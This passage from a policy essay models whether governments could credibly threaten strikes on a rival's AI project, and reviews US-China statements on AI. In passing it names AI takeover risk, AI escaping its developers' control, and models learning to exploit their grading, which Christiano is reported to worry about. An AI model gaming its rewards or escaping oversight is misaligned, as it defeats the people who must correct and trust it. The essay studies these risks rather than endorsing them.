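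Survival stakes support a threat of prevention much better than a threat of retaliation. A government that fears losing its independence to a rival's AI project would want to sabotage the project before it became dangerous, so it would have reason to carry out a threat to do so. That fear adds little credibility to a threat to destroy the rival's cities once the AI has been built, because destroying them would not bring back the government's independence.

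A desperate government might still retaliate, and its rival could not rule this out. Leaders who expected to lose everything would have little reason to fear W, and might launch their missiles out of anger or a sense of duty. But a rival that wanted to govern the country would have strong reason to offer to let its leaders keep something, perhaps their lives and some local authority, and many leaders would accept. A threat of revenge is therefore more believable when the AI's owner intends to exterminate its enemies than when it intends to govern them.

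Even nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack may accomplish nothing. Introducing an interview with Ellsberg, 80,000 Hours reports his view that if either superpower launched its whole arsenal, the nuclear winter would starve most of the attacker's own people within a year, so retaliation would only slightly hasten their deaths.

The change from useful prevention to useless punishment may be gradual. James Fearon, in Perry World House and RAND's collection of essays on the AGI race, points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm does not become a weapon until people have built the factories, settled thousands of small questions and taught an army to use it. If he is right, a government could still attack the factories for some time after the AI existed. This would keep e above zero, but the government would be fighting an opponent already growing stronger.

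### Whether subjugation is worse than nuclear war

Setting L above W assumes that ruin by AI would be worse than nuclear war, which is far from obvious if the danger is foreign rule. A game in the appendices to Patell and Guest's paper makes the same assumption. One state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival must decide whether to go to war before that happens. The rival doesn't know whether the leading state is restrained or aggressive. It would lose c in a war and a larger amount, V, if it were dominated. If nothing reassures the rival, it gains by fighting when V times the chance that the leading state is aggressive exceeds c.

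If domination is twice as bad as war, the rival fights once it thinks the leader is more likely than not to be aggressive. If war is worse than domination, the rival never fights, even if it is certain the leader is aggressive. The paper assumes a state that prefers war to domination. That is reasonable in a paper about how to reassure a frightened state, but it doesn't establish whether China or the United States has that preference.

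The result is less stark in the simpler model because a limited strike brings only a chance of nuclear war. If leaders thought subjugation was half as bad as nuclear war, L would be 40, and they would gain from the first strike in the table if p were above 0.33. They would need to be more worried than before, but they could still rationally strike.

If Fearon is right, L may be lower still. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. It would once have been helpless against a determined great power, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make the Kim government give up its own. If losing the AI race left China relatively poor and weak but about as secure from conquest as North Korea is today, Chinese leaders might put L at 10. The required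 p would then be 1.33, so even certainty about the outcome would not justify the strike.

Fearon also considers the opposite extreme, in which AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. He writes that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing for such powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. In the model, the required p shrinks towards zero as L grows without limit, so a large enough L can justify almost any attack, even bombing on the basis of a rumour. Fearon takes this as a reason not to start by assuming unlimited powers, though a supporter of a worldwide ban might see it as an argument for the ban.

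How bad subjugation would be also depends on who is deciding. Fearon thinks Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. A dictator who expected a foreign conqueror to put him on trial might consider subjugation as bad as nuclear war, while most of his subjects would much rather live under foreign rule than die in a nuclear war. An elected president might think more like the subjects. If so, a dictator's threat to fight for survival would be easier to believe than a democracy's, at least when the feared outcome is domination.

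Extinction is different because nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A leader who cared about future generations could reasonably consider an AI that killed everyone to be several times worse than nuclear war. With L at 400, the government would gain from the effective strike if p were above 0.03, and even from the strike that only delays the project if p were above 0.2. The nuclear winter Ellsberg feared would narrow the difference if the war involved whole arsenals, but a war that began with the bombing of a data centre might end before it reached that scale.

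### When the target would do better to stop

A government may be entirely willing to strike and still fail to deter, because the target has its own calculation to make. Let G be what the target gains if its project succeeds, S what it loses if the threatener strikes, and R what it loses if it stops and a rival wins. If s is the chance of a strike, going ahead is worth (1 − s) × G − s × S and stopping is worth −R. The target therefore does better to stop only when

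s > (G + R) / (G + S).

The fraction on the right is a version of what Ellsberg called the "critical risk". He used the term for the probability of an American attack above which Soviet leaders would prefer launching a surprise nuclear attack to waiting. Applying the term to an AI project is a reconstruction, in which it means the probability of a strike above which the target does better to stop.

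With G at 50, S at 30 and R at 0, the critical risk is 0.625, so a target that thought a strike slightly more likely than not would still go ahead. The critical risk rises to 0.75 when R is 10 and to 1 when R is 30. At 30, the target gains nothing by stopping even if it is certain of a strike. Above 30, it would rather have its data centres bombed than stop.

A believed threat can therefore fail. The objection from Rehman and his RAND colleagues, that halting harms a state about as much as being attacked, holds in the model exactly when R equals S. The threatener's fear for its own survival does not help with this problem. That fear may even be a bad sign, because a technology that could destroy one country if its rival got it first could probably destroy the rival if the order were reversed.

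A limited strike is easier to believe than a nuclear one because the threatener risks less by carrying it out, but it is also less frightening. If the target would lose 10 instead of 30, the critical risk is 0.83 even when R is 0. With nuclear retaliation, the target might lose 300 and the critical risk would fall to 0.14, but the threatener would have much less reason to carry out the threat. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Perry World House and RAND's collection, notes that the destructiveness of nuclear weapons tends to compensate for doubts about whether anyone would use them. It cannot compensate for every doubt, and the critics of massive retaliation thought the chance of nuclear retaliation over a small territory was too low to matter.

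Fear of losing control of AI could lower the critical risk by making success less attractive. Suppose the target sees a one in five chance that its own AI will escape, which would mean a loss of 100. Its expected gain from finishing the project falls from 50 to 20, and with R at 0 the critical risk falls from 0.625 to 0.4. If it puts the chance of escape at one in three, it expects to gain nothing and would stop without a threat. But this holds only if its rivals stop too. An uncontrolled AI built abroad would be just as dangerous as one built at home, so a target that expected its rival to carry on would still face a large R.

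*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest game, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding the possibility of "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The two countries can cooperate to limit the spread of dangerous AI when the game includes growing risks to both, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals.

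Besides stopping or carrying on, the target could attack first, which was the danger Ellsberg had in mind. Suppose a government values peace at 0, striking first at −20 and being struck first at −100. It then prefers to strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. If its enemy's forces are so well protected that it values striking first at −80, the threshold rises to 80 per cent, and it has much less reason to act on an ambiguous warning.

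Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have slightly increased the losses Moscow could expect if it attacked, but they would still have made a first strike more attractive to both sides. Soviet bombers and missiles could easily have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have been useful mainly if the United States fired first.

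Something similar could happen with forces meant for use against data centres. Missiles that can reach a data centre deep inside China can probably reach a command post too, and Chinese leaders could not be sure which was the real target. If stopping also looked ruinous to them, they might see attacking as the least bad choice. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case where strategic desperation led a government into a disastrous war.

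### Assurances that make stopping safer

The threatener can reduce R by making the target less afraid of what will happen after it stops. The simplest way is for the threatener to stop its own project too. If Washington demanded that China halt while American laboratories continued, it would be asking Beijing to accept the danger that Washington found intolerable when China led.

If the threatener means to continue, it has to convince the target that it would not abuse the result. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would never use a decisive advantage to destroy or subjugate them. They want to discourage those rivals from attacking American AI projects, but the same assurances would lower R if the United States made the threat.

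They identify two difficulties that ordinary promises between states face less. First, the promise has to hold after the balance of power has changed, when penalties that look severe now may seem trivial. Second, governments and their intentions change.

A restrained government gains little by spending heavily to show its good intentions. In Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive government would spend as much, because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards and so has even more to gain from avoiding an attack. Rivals would therefore learn nothing from the spending.

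In the game, an aggressive state keeps its promise if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what the state would gain by domination. If the state valued domination at 50 and the damage to its reputation at 5, its promise would be worth very little. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and other governments might no longer be able to impose a penalty.

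They therefore consider putting something more valuable at risk. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rivals. An aggressive America might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to overpower the host and the rival it was attacking at the same time. The number of chips needed is harder to determine. A sacrifice large enough to restrain a government that had superintelligence might be too large for any government to accept beforehand.

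Other proposals would make domination difficult instead of penalizing it. Developers could train American AIs to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or engineers could design weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest call these weapons "active shields", a term from the engineer Eric Drexler. But developers cannot yet make AIs refuse reliably, and either side might learn to fool a weapon's sensors. China would also have to be confident that the United States had no secret data centre running an unrestricted AI, and that a restricted AI would not help design an unrestricted successor.

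These are serious problems, but the target does not need a perfect guarantee. If assurances cut R from 30 to 10, the critical risk falls from 1 to 0.75. A reward for stopping could lower it further. If a share of the AI's benefits left the target 20 better off than it is now, R would be −20 and the critical risk would be 0.375. Mueller thinks that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. For example, a Chinese government that received access to American medical AI every year would have more reason to keep the bargain than one that had received a single large payment. But he warns that reputations change slowly and that people tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

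The target also needs to believe that stopping will spare it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, treats threats and promises as similar because both commit a government to respond in a certain way to what someone else does. A threat to bomb an AI project if it continues is useful only with a promise not to bomb it if it stops. Suppose R is 0 but the target sees a one-in-five chance of being bombed even if it stops, perhaps because the threatener cannot verify that the work has ended. Stopping then carries an expected loss of 6, and the critical risk rises from 0.625 to 0.7. A threatener that found this promise hard to keep could weaken its own threat by talking too much about its determination to strike.

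### Risks that neither government controls

The model assumes that a government weighs the benefits and harms and does whatever is best for it. Ellsberg made a similar assumption in 1960 and admitted that his framework was "in no sense a machine for providing answers". He defended it as a way to ask useful questions, and complained that policymakers who rejected such models as too simple then relied on cruder ones without noticing.

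Some of the model's omissions make a strike look better than it is. A target that expects an attack can bury or scatter its computers, so e may be lower by the time the attack comes. The model also leaves out the cost of a long conventional war. Other omissions make a strike look worse, such as the chance that destroying one project would discourage others.

The most important omission is that a threat does not have to be rational to carry out. Ellsberg (1968) noted in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, that most threats are rather implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener, and he described four ways around this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will forfeit if it backs down, or make the victim unsure what the rational choice would be. It can also appear to be irrational, or actually be irrational, as Hitler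 was.

Uncertainty about superintelligence already makes the target somewhat unsure whether the threat would be carried out. If Chinese leaders cannot tell whether Washington puts the chance of ruin at 5 per cent or 50, they cannot tell whether it would gain by striking. Objectors are right that such uncertainty makes the threatener hesitate. It may also keep the target from concluding that the threat is empty. But with a critical risk of 0.625 or more, the target would stop only if it thought a strike at least 62.5 per cent likely.

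Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance relies on a different kind of uncertainty, the risk that a limited step will lead to a war neither side chose. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, trace this risk to accidents and to leaders' difficulty controlling themselves and other people. For example, a pilot might bomb the wrong building, or a president who planned to stop after one strike might lose his temper when the enemy sinks a ship.

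Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as its conventional strength. A government that feared for its survival could accept a high risk. But if the target believed that its own survival depended on finishing the AI, it would accept a high risk too, and Fearon thinks nuclear war becomes more likely the more intensely both sides care.

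The critical risk falls considerably when the target accounts for the chance that a limited strike leads to nuclear war. Suppose, as before, that the target would suffer a loss of 30 from a limited strike and 300 from a nuclear war. If a tenth of such strikes led to nuclear war, the expected loss from a strike would be 57, and the critical risk would fall from 0.625 to about 0.47 when R is 0, and from 1 to about 0.75 when R is 30. The possibility of an unwanted war could therefore make the target stop even when the direct damage from a strike would not be enough to deter it.

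The target's fear of escalation helps the threatener only to the extent that the target cannot prevent escalation. If nuclear war would begin only by a deliberate decision in Beijing, Chinese leaders could plan to absorb the strike and not retaliate. They would have more to fear if missiles were already on alert and officers were cut off from their commanders, because war could then start without a decision from Beijing.

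The threatener faces the same risk of nuclear war as the target. If it let that risk rise from 0.1 to 0.4, the target's critical risk would fall to about 0.27 when R is 0, so a much less certain strike would make the target stop. But the threatener would then gain by striking only if it saw a more than 53 per cent chance of ruin, rather than 13 per cent. Past some point, making the strike more frightening would give the target good reason to think the threatener would never carry it out.

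## What governments believe is at stake

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published an estimate of the chance that the other's AI will ruin it. Outsiders and the rival government have to infer one from what leaders say, what they sign and what they are prepared to give up. Both governments spoke often about advanced AI in 2025 and 2026, usually as a contest for wealth and power. When they spoke of danger, they seldom meant that one country might use AI to subjugate the other.

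### American statements

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by President Trump calling it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, the administration predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compared the contest to the space race. That comparison does not suggest that the loser would cease to exist, since the Soviet Union lost the race to the moon and remained a superpower for two more decades.

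A Chinese official could still find the plan frightening, because it seeks the kind of unchallenged dominance that writers on MAIM expect China to fear in a rival. American officials described that dominance as a prize, and may not have considered how it would look to the country they hoped to beat.

Vice President J. D. Vance has come closer to describing AI as a matter of survival. When the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 about pausing AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He raised this prospect of domination as a reason to hesitate about stopping American projects and did not suggest attacking Chinese ones.

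In September 2026, Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax and compared it to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he also said the United States must not lose the AI race to China, and that the only guardrails it needed were a smart president and the country itself.

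Trump told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). This makes official statements harder to interpret, because Trump uses the term for AI in general, including products already on sale. If Washington one day warned Beijing that Chinese superintelligence endangered the United States, Chinese officials would have to work out whether Washington meant those products or something far more powerful.

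By November Trump had softened a little. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation of AI but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### Chinese statements

China's plans for AI are mainly economic. In 2017 a plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 the council issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. The 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition and linked it to national security, but neither plan presents a foreign AI project as a danger to China's existence.

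President Xi Jinping talks about loss of control more readily than Trump does. At the White House in September 2026, he said that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes that summit as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Xi also proposed working together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, as Stan reported in *‘Always under human control’* (2026). China complained more pointedly at the time about American export controls on semiconductors, which it argues hold back its companies.

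Xi repeated the point about human control in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), lists it after trade, drugs, illegal immigration and telephone fraud, and Xi asks only for better communication and coordination. The next item is Taiwan, on which he told the Americans to do the right thing and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. He gave no such warning about AI. The order of topics may mean little, and China has had decades to develop its language about Taiwan, but nobody in Washington could have read the remarks on AI as a threat.

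Chinese academics have been similarly calm. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a research centre at Fudan University (2026) judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI remained promising.

### What the two governments agreed to discuss

The talks became more specific during 2026. CSIS observed in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's account of the May summit explicitly mentioned their growing rivalry over technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that talks on AI would focus on keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued for talks on similar grounds, saying that a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen could be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere.

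The United States and China share an interest in preventing terrorists from using AI to carry out attacks. If terrorists used a Chinese model to attack an American power grid, Washington might demand better security at Chinese laboratories, but it would have little reason to bomb them if the terrorists could have used an American model instead.

In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, which some observers compared to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kinds of incident would qualify (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent later described the dialogue as a way to exchange methods of testing advanced models and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China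 AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he used a safety argument to justify racing, saying that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

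None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI either country may build. A government that expected to win the race and thought the result would be harmless could have signed all of them.

Russia's leaders have said less. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which is close to describing domination, but he was encouraging them to study the subject. In Shenzhen, he, Trump and Xi signed a short statement that Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but did not mention AI. The omission is weak evidence about their fears about AI, since a joint declaration can include only what all its signatories accept.

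The strongest warning that both the United States and China have signed dates from November 2023, when they joined Britain, France and 24 other countries at Bletchley Park in acknowledging that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and the Trump administration has not used such language.

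Leaders may privately believe something other than what they say in public. Nixon publicly stood by NATO's nuclear guarantee while dismissing it to his advisers. A country that is ahead in AI also has reason to play down the dangers, because alarm could lead to rules that slow it down, while a country that is behind has reason to play them up. Trump and Xi have each said roughly what those incentives would predict, so they would probably have said much the same whether or not they were frightened. Press could check what officials thought about Berlin because the archives had opened, but nobody outside the two governments can check what officials think about AI.

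### How far informed people differ

Leaders who ask experts how soon advanced AI will arrive can find support for almost any view. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls minimal AGI before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65 per cent. Two days later, in a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Part of the gap arises because Erdil was forecasting something much more advanced than Legg was. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that "a country of geniuses in a data center" was just a few years away.

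These are forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, not of whether it will do harm. Suppose one adviser sees a 70 per cent chance that it arrives within three years and a 2 per cent chance that it then causes a disaster, while another sees a 20 per cent chance of arrival and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it does arrive. The first adviser expects AI sooner, but sees only a 1.4 per cent chance of disaster from AI arriving in that period, against 10 per cent for the second. A government that learned only that its rival's experts expected powerful AI soon would not know whether they were frightened or excited.

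Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

Amodei opposes a general pause but favours slowing down in some circumstances. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", also from November, he proposed letting the government block risky training runs and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an established company wants because they would burden its competitors.

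Sacks interpreted Amodei's warning about danger as an attempt to gain a commercial advantage. He may have been right, since Amodei's company competes with others. But a White House that interprets an American executive's warning this way is unlikely to interpret a warning from Beijing more charitably.

Disagreement among experts also makes a foreign government's fear easier to believe. Officials in Washington can see that some of the best-known American researchers are alarmed, so they know that a foreign government could sincerely share that alarm. But they cannot tell which experts Xi listens to.

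### Why real fear can look like a pretext

The American political scientist Robert Jervis studied how governments misread one another. In a 1968 article, "Hypotheses on Misperception", and a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, he argued that many of these misreadings follow regular patterns. One is that leaders who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that those intentions are clear to others. Another is that people overlook how well the evidence for their own view may fit a different one.

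The Korean War illustrates the first. In early October 1950, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops advanced into North Korea. American officials largely dismissed this as a bluff. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, knew that the United States did not mean to attack China and thought the Chinese must know it too. China entered the war within weeks. Historians still disagree about how much Mao acted out of fear for China's security and how much out of revolutionary ambition, but Acheson was wrong to think that China had no grounds for fear.

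American leaders could make the same mistake about AI, and see a threat against an American data centre as an attempt to use force to win a race that China was losing. Chinese leaders, meanwhile, might think the danger so obvious that they needed to explain only what they would do about it. They would then focus on proving that they could destroy the data centre, without making their motive clear to the Americans.

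The chip controls illustrate the second pattern. An American official may see them as a precaution against a dangerous technology, while a Chinese official may see them as a way to keep China poor and weak, and the controls fit both views. Chinese officials can also cite President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who said in September 2022, three weeks before the first sweeping controls, that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. If Washington later threatened a Chinese project because it feared for humanity, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that Washington was still trying to keep its lead.

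There is some evidence that Chinese observers think this way. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further. The commentators recognised that Washington was afraid, but thought it feared losing a competition. State media write partly for a domestic audience and may not reflect what Xi believes. Still, if an invitation to talk can arouse this much suspicion, an ultimatum would probably arouse more.

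Some of this suspicion is sensible. If the country in the lead stopped whenever a rival claimed to be terrified, the rival could win time to catch up just by making the claim. Jervis recognised that governments can also err by being too trusting, as Britain did in the 1930s when it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A target that doubts a sincere threat may therefore be following a policy that would serve it well against most insincere ones. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes analysts who warn that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff", but a call for mutual trust does not help either country judge when trusting the other would be safe.

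### Acts that would reveal real fear

Jervis partly answered this in an earlier book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He distinguished signals, such as diplomatic notes, which a liar can send as easily as an honest government, from indices, which observers trust because they seem hard to fake. Fearon later described two ways to make a signal believable. A government can accept a loss immediately, whatever happens next, or arrange to suffer one later if it backs down.

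The obvious sacrifice for a government that fears losing control of AI is to restrain development at home, as Yudkowsky suggested. Neither the United States nor China has done so. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took to mean without new guardrails. China makes companies register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, but those rules mainly concern content and do not stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model. Both sides' promise to keep humans involved in military decisions requires little sacrifice, because commanders generally want to stay in charge anyway, and neither side can easily check whether the other keeps it.

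Trump's public statements may have weakened any threat he makes to attack a rival's AI project on grounds of survival. A president who had told voters that a foreign AI might kill their children would look weak if he then let a rival finish building it. Trump told them that such fears were a hoax, so an attack based on them would be harder to explain. He is freer to act to prevent Chinese domination, since he has said repeatedly that the United States cannot afford to lose to China.

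Fear of domination is harder to demonstrate, because ambition would explain racing ahead in AI just as well. A better test is what a government would give up to slow its rival. China could offer trade concessions, or even promise restraint over Taiwan, in return for limits on American AI. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's mentions such an offer.

The trade in chips also suggests that neither government is desperate. Bessent told his interviewer that China could still buy the H200, a second-tier AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, under licence, but had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own. American leaders would probably not license any such sales if they expected Chinese AI to destroy their country. If Chinese leaders expected American AI to subjugate them within a few years, they would probably buy as many of the chips as they could.

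American officials may instead think that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and Chinese officials may dislike that dependence or suspect that the chips contain hidden controls. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips, so refusing American ones means accepting a long delay for the sake of self-reliance. That choice makes more sense for a government preparing for a long competition than for one that fears imminent defeat.

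The United States did tighten its rules in the same week, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the curbs could test the fragile détente between the two countries. That risk and the lost business are real drawbacks, but a government that only wanted to stay ahead might accept them too, so the curbs are weak evidence that the United States acted out of fear rather than ambition.

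### How quickly beliefs could change

Supporters of the survival argument, such as Hendrycks and Khoja, can fairly reply that all this describes governments before the danger was clear. Governments have sometimes changed their minds quickly. In February 2020 few Western leaders were considering closing schools and shops because of a new virus, but by the end of March most had done so.

Officials' views of AI have already changed. Carnegie notes that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 found weaknesses in software that experts had missed for decades, and that Bessent warned that criminals or others might use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of Trump and Xi's agenda. As recently as May, their governments had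 mainly discussed non-state actors. Demonstrations seem to impress officials more than forecasts do, and AI companies are likely to provide more demonstrations.

So far, though, greater concern has led to dialogue and an incident channel. These may be the natural first steps for a worried government, or they may show that officials regard AI as one more risk to manage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei doubts that politics can keep up and compares political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. The virus also caused deaths that anyone could count, whereas a superintelligence project might do no visible harm until it was nearly finished.

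Deterrence would also require China's leaders to change their minds about the stakes, and American officials to recognize that they had. Suppose secret briefings convinced Xi next spring that an American project would probably end in China's subjugation. American analysts would still judge the next warning partly by years of Chinese documents about industrial policy and good governance. Xi could tell Trump directly through the incident channel, but that alone would not give Trump a reason to believe him.

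Some actions would be hard to explain except by fear. One would be naming AI in a nuclear doctrine. Russia revised its published conditions for using nuclear weapons in November 2024, and a nuclear state that added a foreign AI project to its own conditions would be making a public commitment it could not quietly abandon. Washington could also end all sales of AI chips to China and cap the size of American training runs, or Beijing could open its largest data centres to foreign inspectors in exchange for access to American ones. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and an agreement there to limit training would be the first sign that either was willing to give up progress for safety.

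The timing of such an act would affect how a rival interpreted it. If China first declared AI a threat to its survival just as American laboratories pulled further ahead, Washington would suspect a trick to slow them down. A government that raised the alarm while it was ahead would be much easier to believe. If Bessent is right that the United States leads, it is the only country that could do that now.

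## Whether gradual progress ever presents a moment to strike

The model of striking and waiting assumed that a government decides once, based on one estimate of the danger, but AI projects grow by stages. A company adds a hall to its data centre, trains a somewhat better model, and lets that model run a few more experiments. A government that felt threatened would have to decide again at each stage, and each time it might find good reasons to wait. Massive retaliation had a similar weakness. Nobody expected Eisenhower to start a nuclear war because Chinese soldiers had landed on an islet off Quemoy, or because they had then landed on the next one.

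### Why small steps defeat large threats

Strategists call this kind of encroachment "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics*, a 2021 study, traces the term to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have made his rivals cut off ever larger parts of their own party like slices of sausage. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling illustrates the method with a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child dangles his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are telling him not to swim too far out.

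Schelling thought that even firm commitments leave marginal cases unclear. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers have wandered over its border. An opponent can therefore try a small trespass, call it an accident if it meets resistance, and go further if it does not. Eisenhower and Dulles were deliberately vague about Quemoy. They said their response to an attack there would depend on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan).

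Each step the defender tolerates also makes the next one harder to oppose. Schelling wrote that if the United States let the Soviets have California and then fought for Texas, the Soviets could sue for breach of promise. Similarly, a government that had said nothing while a rival automated a third of its AI research would struggle to explain why automating half was intolerable.

Salami tactics can fail, as the Soviets found in Cuba in 1962. Schelling suggested that a defender who occasionally overreacts may discourage small trespasses, because the opponent cannot tell which one will provoke him. But if overreacting might start a nuclear war, the defender can't risk it often.

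### A project in five steps

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a rival's AI project advances in five steps, each of which adds 4 percentage points to the chance that it will ruin the country making the threat. As in the earlier model, a limited strike brings a one-in-ten chance of nuclear war and at first removes 60 per cent of the danger, so it is worthwhile once the danger exceeds about 13 per cent. Each step adds far less than that, but together the five add up to 20 per cent.

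| Step | Danger so far | Share a strike would remove | Strike pays if danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company builds a larger data centre | 4% | 60% | 13% |
| AI writes nearly all its code | 8% | 50% | 16% |
| AI runs experiments without supervision | 12% | 40% | 20% |
| The company copies its best models to other sites | 16% | 30% | 27% |
| AI designs its successor and people only approve the result | 20% | 20% | 40% |

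If a strike stayed as effective as it was at the start, the government would gain by striking at the fourth step. AI is easier to deal with in this respect than a series of small conquests, because one attack on an AI project can reduce the danger that all the earlier steps have created. A war over the fifth island would recover only that island unless the defender also retook the other four.

In the table, though, a strike becomes less effective as the company spreads its work around and its researchers learn things they would still know after an attack. The danger rises at every step, but the danger needed to justify a strike rises faster, so the government never gains by attacking.

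If a farsighted government knew at the first step that the other four would follow, it would put the danger at 20 per cent and would gain by striking at once. But projects run out of money or disappoint their backers. If the government saw an even chance that this one would stop after the first step, it would put the danger at 12 per cent, just too low to justify a strike. By the third step it might be certain that the project would continue, but a strike would then only break even. By the fourth it would be too late, so the government could judge sensibly at every step and still never strike.

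Milder measures do better, since the cyberattack in the earlier model, which was worthwhile above 8 per cent, would be worthwhile from the third step onwards. A country can therefore answer small steps with small responses, as MAIM's escalation ladder is designed to allow. But David Abecassis, the MIRI researcher who wrote *Refining MAIM*, reports that in tabletop exercises the two countries' sabotage commonly slowed both AI programmes without stopping either. He had not yet seen a scenario in which even missile strikes halted AI development, though he admits that his sample is small.

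### Where to draw a line

The usual remedy for salami tactics is a red line, a step that the threatener says in advance will bring a response. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three concern this line. The target must be unable to do what the threatener fears without crossing it, and the threatener must be able to monitor it and to communicate it clearly. A fourth condition is that the target weighs costs and benefits at all. The other three closely match Kaufmann's requirements of means, sufficient harm and will, and survival stakes help mainly with will.

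Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that stage to last months and be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a country let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, even its allies would have reason for grave concern.

This line is close to the danger, so a government would have a strong reason to enforce it. Abecassis objects that it is about as late as a line could be. A country already using AI to write software might need little time to turn the same systems into a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. It could also approach the line gradually, since AI's help to researchers grows smoothly and there may be no particular day on which research becomes "fully automated".

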